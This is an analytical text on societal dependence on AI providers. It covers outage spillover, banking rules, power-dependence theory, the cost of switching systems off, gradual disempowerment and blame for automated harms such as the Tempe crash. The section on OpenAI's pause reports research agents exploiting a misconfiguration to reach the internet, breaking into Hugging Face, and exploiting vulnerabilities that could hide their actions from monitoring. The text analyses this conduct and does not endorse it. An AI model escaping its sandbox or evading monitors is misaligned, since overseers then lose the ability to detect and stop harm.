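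Other assumptions in the model fit AI services poorly. Each station in the model has exactly one server, while Anthropic has several suppliers of computing. The model also assumes that failed stations never recover, but all three AI services had recovered by 10:07. Finally, the formula describes networks with thousands of members, and only a handful of companies provide the leading AI models. The formula therefore can't predict how large an AI outage would have to be to spread everywhere.

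Failures could more plausibly spread between competing AI services through extra load. Suppose three providers can each handle 100 requests a second and normally receive 70. If one fails and 80% of its requests move to the other two in equal parts, each receives 98, which is within its capacity. If 90% move, each receives 101.5, and a queue starts to grow, as it did for Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco. If the overload then stops both services, a small difference in how many customers switch determines whether one provider fails or all three do.

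This collapse would also be abrupt, but providers could prevent it by rejecting the excess requests, which are only 1.5 of every 101.5 in this example. Each company that sets up automatic switching as a precaution increases the share of requests that move in an outage, which makes the remaining providers more likely to fail.

### Rules for banks and insurers

Financial regulators already require firms to answer questions much like those in the test for obligate reliance. In the UK, banks and insurers have to identify their important services, such as payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption the service can undergo before causing intolerable harm. The tolerance includes a time limit that works like the tolerated outage time. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. They also have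 to map the people, technology and suppliers behind each service, which should reveal any AI model the service needs.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that reliance on a few AI providers could create risks for the whole financial system, especially if firms couldn't move quickly to alternatives. An outage of one or more widely used models could leave many firms unable to provide vital services at the same time. The committee didn't estimate how likely this scenario was.

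In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, a third of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named. Two banks that use different models may therefore still depend on the same cloud provider.

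The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked good data on which suppliers firms depended on and how easily firms could replace them. The board can make recommendations but cannot enforce them.

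The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set binding rules since 17 January 2025. DORA doesn't single out AI, but its definition of digital services is broad enough to cover a model that a provider runs for a bank. The bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the bank must also consider before signing how easily it could replace the supplier, and it must have a tested exit plan.

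Under DORA, European supervisors also directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This oversight could help with a fault at a cloud company like the one in July, but not with a mistake OpenAI makes in its own software. The UK has had similar powers since January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government hadn't yet designated any companies. It urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers, and called for stress tests specific to AI.

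Such tests would address a weakness in rules that apply firm by firm. If 30 banks share a provider and all name the same second provider in their exit plans, each plan may work when a bank tries it alone. But if the first provider fails, all 30 would move at once, and the second may not have enough capacity. No single bank can see this overlap, but supervisors who collect the banks' registers and exit plans could.

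### Comparing the fallbacks

The cheapest fallback is to wait. Every service was back within four hours on 3 September, so an insurance office whose customers will accept a delay of ten days wouldn't have needed anything else. A company that answers customers' questions live might tolerate only a few minutes. Waiting is also no use if a provider ends access for good. Other remedies protect against different failures:

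| Remedy | Helps if | Doesn't help if |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider | One provider fails or ends access | Both rely on the part that failed, the second is overloaded, or the switch fails |
| Locally run model | Outside providers or the internet connection fail | The site loses power, or the work needs a stronger model |
| Manual procedure | All AI systems fail | There are too few trained people for the work |
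| Reduced service | A fallback can handle only part of the load | All the work is urgent |
| Drills | Another fallback has a flaw that staff can fix in time | There is no other fallback |

A locally run model is one that an organisation keeps on its own computers, usually a model that anyone can download. It is often less capable than the best commercial models, and a small organisation may run it less reliably than a big provider would. It can still be a better backup than a second provider. Suppose the main provider is down 1% of the time and the local model 5%, but their failures share no causes. Both are then down together 1% × 5% = 0.05% of the time. Two providers that are each down 1% of the time and share a tenth of their failures are down together 0.11% of the time, more than twice as often. The local model loses this advantage if it can't do the work well enough.

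A manual procedure is the only remedy in the table that still works if every AI model is unavailable, but it needs enough staff who have stayed in practice. Reducing the service makes up for some of a shortage of such staff. At the insurance office, for example, six clerks could still settle the urgent claims by hand.

Companies can test these measures with drills. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a task and checking whether staff can finish it without asking for new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for engineers. This takes some working time and could disrupt customers if the fallback fails, so it makes sense to start with work that can wait. A company that used Claude with Grok as its backup could have passed such a drill in August and still lost access to both in September. To prepare for a common-cause failure, it would have to practise with both switched off.

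## How dependence changes who is in control

A company that can keep operating when both of its AI providers are unavailable gives each provider less power over it in a dispute. The American sociologist Richard Emerson explained why in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that this power equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants something that A controls, and shrinks as B finds other ways to get it.

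Suppose two insurance offices use the same AI model and the provider raises its price by 50%. An office that can switch providers in two days may refuse the increase, while one that needs two months will probably pay it for at least that long. The provider has more power over the office that needs two months, even though it offers both the same product on the same terms.

Power in this sense is a potential, so the provider has it even if it never raises the price. Two parties can also have power over each other, as a hospital and its software vendor do. Emerson pointed out that equal dependence doesn't eliminate power, because two parties who badly need each other can each demand a great deal.

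He also described four ways to correct an imbalance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, find another source, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to dealing with them. A hospital could drop the uses of AI that matter least, maintain a fallback, help its provider test new products, or negotiate jointly with other hospitals.

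Emerson's principle makes predictions, but nobody can use it to calculate an amount of power, because wanting something and having alternatives to it have no natural units. In *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks*, Cook and Emerson (1978) found in laboratory bargaining games that people with more alternative partners got better deals.

### Users and providers

Providers often use their power in routine decisions, without any dispute. For example, TecAdmin's guide for programmers, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), describes how OpenAI gave six months' notice in June 2026 that it would shut down several older models on 11 December. OpenAI won't redirect requests to newer models, so software that still calls GPT-5 will get an error. Versions that customers have trained further on their own examples will stop working on the same day.

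Customers can't prevent the shutdown, but the alternatives limit what it costs them. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 mini, a cheap model, with GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output. A company that uses 10 million tokens (word fragments) of input and 2 million of output a day would pay $20 a day instead of $6.50, or $2 if GPT-6 Luna is good enough for its work. OpenAI therefore has the most power over customers who need something better than Luna and can't easily move to another company's model.

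OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor was more openly hostile. SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, completed its purchase of the coding tool on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because of the conduct of two companies that SpaceX now owns. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

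The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but it also said it would not supply Cursor with future models, so part of the withdrawal began immediately.

Losing OpenAI's models could have hurt Cursor's reputation more than its usage figures suggest, because Cursor had become popular for letting developers choose among several companies' models. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, though he had reason to play down the loss. Truell also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", but their contract let OpenAI cancel after a sale, so Cursor had no guarantee of neutrality.

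Developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor did not have to rely on Cursor's contract with OpenAI. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that they could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to the editor and paid standard prices. With 76 days to prepare, most of them could probably have kept working without a break.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The agreement also adds Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX and its customers may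 use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

It is hard to say who had more power. OpenAI may have used the threat of a cutoff to get the protections it wanted, or it may have given way because it wanted the business. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wants more revenue before it lists on the stock market and that SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent its data centres, but neither is confirmed. The developers had the least influence of anyone involved. They had no part in the dispute, yet they spent three months preparing for a cutoff that didn't happen.

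### Providers and states

Unlike an ordinary customer, a state can forbid an AI company to operate. The company needs the state's permission, its courts and often its contracts, while the state may want the company's models for its armed forces, its officials and its economy. Alternatives also affect who has control. The Pentagon could remove Claude because other companies had models, but the removal still took seven months.

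A state with fewer alternatives is in a weaker position. Herrera uses the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which others act rather than to win a particular dispute. In AI, this power comes from control of finance, computing, supply chains and standards. Countries that don't lead in AI, such as Herrera's examples of Spain and Chile, may use it widely without controlling what it runs on.

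Emerson's principle implies that a government has less power over an AI provider that depends little on its market. If Chile banned a provider, the provider would lose a small part of its sales, but Chilean firms that had built their work around its models might lose months replacing them. Chile has as much legal authority over its territory as the United States has over its own, yet a threat to use it would worry the provider much less. Several small states could threaten a larger loss by acting together, as the members of the European Union do when they set common rules.

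### Can an AI system hold power?

Emerson's principle is about people and groups, who can make demands. When a diabetic depends completely on insulin, whoever can withhold it or set conditions for supplying it has power over the diabetic, but the insulin itself does not. Most AI systems today are like insulin in this respect. If a hospital can't do without its scan-reading software, the software company gains power over the hospital, and so does anyone who can cut the company off.

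People who depend on an AI system can end up changing what they do to suit it, even if the system never bargains with them. An office may rewrite its forms so that the model can read them, or stop offering a kind of policy that the model handles badly. But the model isn't overcoming anyone's resistance, and nobody could get better terms by negotiating with it. It is clearer to call this a constraint, like the one a river places on a town on its banks, and to reserve the word "power" for parties that can set conditions on their cooperation.

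An AI agent that pursued a goal over a long time could become such a party. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that gaining resources, or simply continuing to run, could help an agent complete its task even if it did not want power for its own sake. They add that this depends on the agent and its constraints, and that capable systems do not necessarily seek power or resist human intervention. An agent would also need some way to withhold its work or make stopping it harmful to people. People who depend heavily on the agent would already have given it such a way, because stopping it would hurt them whether or not it had planned this.

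### Authority that costs too much to use

People can keep formal authority over an AI system, which is the right to stop or change it, while losing practical control, which is the ability to do so without unacceptable consequences. For example, a hospital director or a regulator may have every right to switch off a system but be unable to accept the consequences of doing so.

Suppose that stopping a system costs $1 million a day until other arrangements are in place, and that letting it run risks a harm of $100 million. Stopping pays if:

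probability of harm × $100 million > recovery time in days × $1 million

Suppose stopping an AI system costs $1 million for each day of recovery and would prevent a harm costing $100 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the harm is more than 2% likely when recovery takes two days, but the threshold rises to 60% when recovery takes sixty days. A manager who thinks the harm is 10% likely should therefore stop the system in the first case but keep it running in the second, although the danger and the manager's authority are the same in both. If recovery takes more than 100 days, stopping isn't worthwhile even when the harm is certain.

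A long recovery time also means the manager needs much stronger evidence. A single odd result might be enough to suggest a 2% chance of harm, but evidence that the chance is more than 60% may arrive only once the harm has begun.

The formula assumes that stopping prevents the whole harm and costs the same every day. The daily cost may rise steeply once the outage lasts longer than people can tolerate, which makes stopping even less attractive. A fallback makes stopping more attractive. If it covers 80% of the daily loss, sixty days cost $12 million, and the required probability drops from 60% to 12%.

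The result also depends on who bears the harm. If the company running the system would bear only $10 million of it and the public the rest, the company gains from stopping the system only when the chance of harm is above 20%, even with a two-day recovery. A regulator who counts all the harm would want to stop the system at 2%.

### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026 OpenAI faced a decision of this kind about its own models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that an internal research model had exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and other internal work in which they used tools. It resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards and no internet access during training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents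 Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months.

The pause is only weak evidence of OpenAI's power over its customers, because it seems to have affected the company's own research and not the products it sells. But it shows that a provider can decide by itself to stop its most capable models. If OpenAI had also switched off tool use in its public products, every company whose agents relied on them would have had to stop those agents or switch providers immediately, even if it disagreed about the danger.

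The case is more informative about practical control. OpenAI's researchers use its models in their work, so stopping the models disrupted that work. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted the cost and delays, so it evidently still had practical control over the models it stopped. It hasn't published a figure for the cost, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to deciding otherwise.

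OpenAI also found a way to make stopping less disruptive. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each remaining workload separately. An organisation that can restart the safe parts of its work first loses less per day than one that has to keep everything off until it solves the last problem.

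Practical control also requires knowing what a system is doing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. If monitoring misses the actions that make a harm likely, a manager may estimate its probability at 1% and see no reason to stop, however short the recovery time.

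### The argument for gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose practical control over its own institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system ever tries to seize power and AI capabilities never jump suddenly.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also because the institutions can't function without human work. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and people can refuse. It therefore has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders care little about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because no society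 has ever been without it.

They then argue that AI will reduce the need for people. A company that keeps human staff when AI does the work better and more cheaply will lose to its competitors, and a state that does so may fall behind its rivals. In Emerson's terms, AI gives institutions an alternative to people, which reduces people's power over them. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a week, 60 of them from wages. If half of all workers strike, it loses 30 units a week. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and wages bring in only 10 units, the same strike loses the government 5, so it can ignore the strikers more easily even though they still have the right to strike.

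The forecast that AI will replace most human work so far rests more on reasoning about competition than on employment figures. In the survey of senior executives described earlier, nine in ten reported no effect on employment over three years. This doesn't refute the forecast, which concerns far more capable systems than those in use during most of that period.

The argument also requires that institutions serve people less well as the institutions need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a future with states funded by oil. A government with enough oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens, and many such governments give citizens little say. The comparison is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about whether oil causes this lack of say. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general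 tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is.

Pensioners also complicate this premise, because rich countries spend heavily on them although they no longer work. But pensioners vote and have working children, and today's workers expect to retire. Pensioners' position may depend on living in a society that still needs most of its adults to work, so it is uncertain evidence of what would happen in a society that needed very few.

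Kulveit and colleagues add that failures in one institution can worsen those in others. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that raise those profits further. AI could also produce more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions. If this went far enough, people might be unable to command resources or influence decisions, and perhaps eventually unable to secure what they need to live.

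A loss of influence isn't necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent loss, because people may still have effective rights to decide, ways to replace the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost every realistic way to reverse it. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons why these ways might weaken together, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

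### Law, voting and ownership

One objection is that the law protects people whether or not anyone needs their work. Courts enforce the rights of children and of people too ill to work. Another is that politicians would still need votes, which AI can't supply as long as elections are honest. People could also own shares in AI companies, directly or through pension funds, and live on the profits instead of wages.

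Kulveit and colleagues' main reply is that law, voting and property are all part of the same institutions that may stop serving people. A constitution works because judges, officials and police officers carry it out. At present, a government that ignored an election would need many of them, as well as soldiers, to cooperate, and some would refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, the government would need far fewer people. Ownership has a similar weakness, because a shareholder's claim depends on the state to enforce it, and owners who can't follow what their companies do may have little say in how AI runs them.

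This reply makes it clear that legal rights alone aren't enough, but not that they would fail. People who can still vote could require human judges and police officers while those jobs exist, and could tax AI companies before wages stop mattering. Whether they would do so in time depends largely on politics. The reply is also weaker where ownership is widely spread, because a government that turned against shareholders would be turning against most of its voters.

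The argument doesn't depend on an AI system having goals of its own. Developers may remove that danger by building systems that do what people want, but a company's AI would then serve the company, and an army of machines would serve whoever commanded it.

### Do AI's needs give people lasting leverage?

The opposite view is that people will keep their power because AI systems need so much from them, from electricity to legal permission. By Emerson's principle, these needs do give someone power, but how much they help people in general depends on who controls each input, whether those who control it can act together, and what they would lose by withholding it.

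| Input | Who controls it | Can they act together? | What withholding it would cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators, subject to governments | Yes, within a country, if the government orders it | Revenue, and every service that runs on the AI systems |
| Advanced chips | A handful of companies and the states that regulate them | Fairly easily, because there are few of them | A large share of their sales |
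| Maintenance | Technicians and electricians | Through unions | Wages, and perhaps their jobs |
| New text and ratings | Millions of writers, users and contractors | Hardly | Readers for writers, pay for contractors |
| Legal permission | Governments | Within a country, yes, but across borders only by agreement | Tax revenue, growth and military strength |

Companies and governments control most of the inputs whose loss would stop AI systems fastest, such as electricity for data centres. Ordinary people can't cut these off themselves, so they benefit from this leverage only if companies and governments act on their behalf, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt they will do. A government that relied on AI companies for most of its revenue would be unlikely to side with the public against them.

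Technicians are an exception because they directly control an essential input. A long strike by the staff of many data centres would be hard to ignore. But these workers are a small part of the population, with their own interests, and robots may eventually do some of their repairs. Writers and raters are far more numerous, but a developer would hardly notice if a thousand of them stopped working, and it could rely on older text for a while if many more did.

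Governments have the broadest authority, but AI work can move from one country to another. Suppose ten countries each host a tenth of the world's AI computing, and each country's data centres can take on 25% more work. If one or two countries shut theirs down, the others can take over all the work. If a third joins them, there is a shortage, because the other seven would each have to take on 43% more. The first country to act would lose its AI industry without slowing AI down, unless at least two others joined it. In practice, some data centres would be much harder to replace than others, which would give their host countries more leverage than this example suggests.

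Withholding an input can also hurt the party that controls it more than anyone else. SpaceX could switch off much of the computing that Anthropic rents, but it would lose $1.25 billion a month. A government that ordered a national shutdown might also stop hospitals, payments and tax offices that had come to rely on the same data centres. The stopping-cost formula then applies to the whole country, so the longer essential services would take to recover, the more certain of danger the government would have to be before it acted.

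AI and people can therefore become more dependent on each other at the same time, and the threat to cut AI off can become less believable even as AI uses more electricity and chips. The threat would be more believable if a country's hospitals and payment systems could run without AI for as long as a shutdown might last. It would also help if grid operators could disconnect some data centres and leave others running. These measures cost money every year, and governments would have to pay for them well before they wanted to use the leverage.

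## Who is responsible for a jointly produced outcome

A government that never paid for a fallback might have to leave a dangerous AI system running because its hospitals couldn't operate without it. If the system then harmed patients, the minister in charge could say that switching it off would have harmed more. That may excuse the minister, but the blame might still belong to the company that built the system, the hospitals that came to depend on it, or earlier ministers who didn't pay for a fallback.

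### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people deserve blame only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had enough control to do something else. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because a supplier mislabelled the bottle lacks that knowledge, and a nurse whose arm somebody knocks lacks that control.

Dependence on an AI system can weaken both. At the insurance office described earlier, six clerks have to approve 200 drafted decisions a day, or about 33 each. This leaves about 14 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day. Settling a claim by hand takes 48 minutes, so the clerks have to take much of each draft on trust. After years of only checking, they may also no longer recognise subtle mistakes.

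Sometimes a person can see that the output is wrong but has no time to refuse it, like someone supervising a self-driving car who notices a danger one second before impact. In other cases there is enough time but no other way to do the work. If the clerks discovered that the system was treating some customers unfairly, they would have the formal authority to reject its drafts but no practical control over it, because rejecting them would leave most customers waiting.

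These excuses cover only what a person couldn't do. A clerk who approves drafts without opening them, or who notices unfair decisions and tells nobody, is still to blame for that. The excuses also don't cover the manager who decided that six clerks were enough.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States but doesn't assign fault or blame, so its findings are only evidence about who was responsible.

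The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or some other object. It discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. It also couldn't represent a pedestrian who meant to cross away from a crosswalk. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, and had programmed the software to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

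The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She told investigators she had been paying attention to the car's tablet, but its data showed no sign of this. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

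Uber had removed other protections. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was in control, because the two radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two.

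The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

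### Many hands and the nearest person

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Technology can make this worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and the more complex the system, the harder it is to ascribe responsibility.

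Each contributor to the Tempe crash could shift responsibility to another. The engineers who delayed the braking counted on an operator to take over. The managers who removed the second operator could say that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Vasquez could say that Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they had contributed and whether their excuses held up, instead of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group equally. Outsiders can't do this for the Tempe crash because the NTSB attributes most of the decisions to Uber's self-driving division and not to particular people.

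When it is too hard to tell who did what, the blame may fall on the person closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

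Tempe fits her description only in part. Uber's choices had left Vasquez as the last safeguard, and she alone was punished. But she had more control than the term suggests, because she could have put her phone away. However, NTSB investigators concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that long distraction is a typical effect of complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. She deserved some of the blame, but it is hard to believe she deserved all of the criminal punishment.

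### Was there a responsibility gap?

Both accounts assume that somebody is to blame and that the difficulty is finding the right person. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the possibility that nobody is. The makers and operators of ordinary machines can predict what the machines will do, so it is fair to hold them responsible. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle. Matthias concluded that it would be wrong to hold them responsible for this behaviour. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

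Tempe is a poor example of this gap. Nobody could have predicted exactly how the software would misclassify Herzberg, but Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported such crossings, and it had trained them for these encounters. The software couldn't predict Herzberg's path partly because its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, not because it had learned something strange.

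Some philosophers reply that there is generally no gap, because someone always chose to build and deploy the system. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that people decide whether a gap arises, since they choose how to design machines and what to demand of those who use them. A company that releases a learning system can't predict each error but knows there will be errors. If it releases the system without reasonable precautions, it is to blame for the resulting harm, much as a builder who leaves a hole uncovered is to blame no matter who falls in.

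This reply works well for Uber, but it is less convincing if a company took every reasonable precaution and its system still did something no one could have foreseen. Blaming the company would then mean blaming it for bad luck. The law can still make the company pay victims, since compensation doesn't always require blame.

The reply also assumes that whoever deploys the system had a real choice. A manager who takes over the insurance office after it has shrunk to six clerks didn't choose the AI system and can't run the office without it. If anyone made the choice, it was an earlier manager.

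### Conditions for meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that a system must meet for people to keep meaningful control over it, and so be responsible for what it does. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

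Uber's car failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is a reason to brake whether or not there is a crosswalk, and hitting someone at a lower speed is better than hitting them at 39 miles an hour. The software wasn't designed to respond properly to either consideration.

Whether the tracing condition was met is less certain. Vasquez had training in the system's limits and knew that monitoring it was her job, but she probably understood the braking delay less well than the engineers did. The engineers understood it but may not have felt answerable for a crash. Uber had no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The necessary understanding and sense of accountability may therefore have existed in the company, but not in any one person.

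These conditions are more useful before a launch than after an accident. Designers can check them in advance, but they don't determine how to divide blame once a system has failed to meet them. A company also has to keep checking, because a system that meets the tracing condition at launch may fail it three years later, after the engineers who understood the system have left.

### Responsibility for creating the dependence

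A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we still blame them because they chose to drink and then drive while they were still in control. Similarly, if an overseer depends on an AI system that they can't check, refuse or replace, responsibility falls on whoever earlier put them in that position or let the fallback lapse. Those people are responsible only if they met the usual conditions at that time, which are that they could foresee the danger and had another option.

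Uber met both conditions fairly clearly. Researchers had for decades documented complacency among people who monitor automation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's own reviews of in-car video had also caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, but it still rarely reviewed the videos, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's before the crash.

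Uber's later conduct is evidence that it had other options. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put two operators in each car, added a camera system that sounded an alert if the driver looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. These measures may have been easier to adopt because Uber was now testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles an hour. But a second operator was practical before the crash, since Uber had used one until the previous autumn.

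Warnings also make ignorance a weaker excuse for regulators. Smith, the legal scholar who wrote about Waymo's traffic jams in San Francisco, had already joined a colleague in calling for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended studying how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations. If a city can't evacuate because too few people can drive its buses, officials who ignored this advice could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

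One objection is that nobody may have decided to become dependent. At the insurance office, four clerks left over two years, and each time a manager reasonably saw no need for a replacement. With customers willing to wait ten working days and a change of provider taking eight, the office can hold out for:

working days = 100 × clerks ÷ (200 − 10 × clerks)

This gives 8.2 days with nine clerks, which is just enough to change providers, but only 6.7 days with eight, which is too short. The second departure therefore turned optional reliance on the provider into obligate reliance. Yet both managers did the same thing when they left a post empty, and it would be odd to blame only the second.

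It makes more sense to blame the office for never doing the calculation. A firm can give one person the job of repeating it whenever staffing, workload or suppliers change, and require that person's approval for any change that would take the result below the limit. If senior managers knew that the office relied on the system but gave nobody this job, they are responsible for that omission, even if each small choice was reasonable.

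This answer is weaker when different organisations make the small choices, as when several banks each pick the same backup provider. Until a supervisor has the power to collect their plans, a dependence can build up that nobody deserves blame for. Governments can still decide who should pay to reduce it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act assigns some of this responsibility in advance for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the AI systems used for these purposes. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they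 have reason to think it poses a risk.

These duties don't apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The two articles address some of the excuses better than others. Training helps overseers recognise mistakes, and a stop function lets them refuse an output. But neither article requires a deployer to keep another way of doing the work, so an organisation could comply fully and still be unable to carry on if someone pressed the stop button. Neither limits how many decisions one person may oversee, although a regulator could argue that 14 minutes per claim isn't the "support" that Article 26 requires. These duties may not apply to the insurance office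 at all, because the Act lists the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk but not the settling of claims.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. To get compensation, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if it is likely. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as a wrongly refused insurance claim.

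The directive also closes part of the gap that Matthias described. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective, and manufacturers stay liable for faults caused by their later updates. But manufacturers can generally still escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Harm from some of the least predictable failures may therefore go uncompensated, depending on how each country applies this defence.

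Courts outside Europe have mostly applied older rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its website, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It also saw no reason for the customer to have checked one part of the website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to avoid when a company offers a chatbot as part of its own service.

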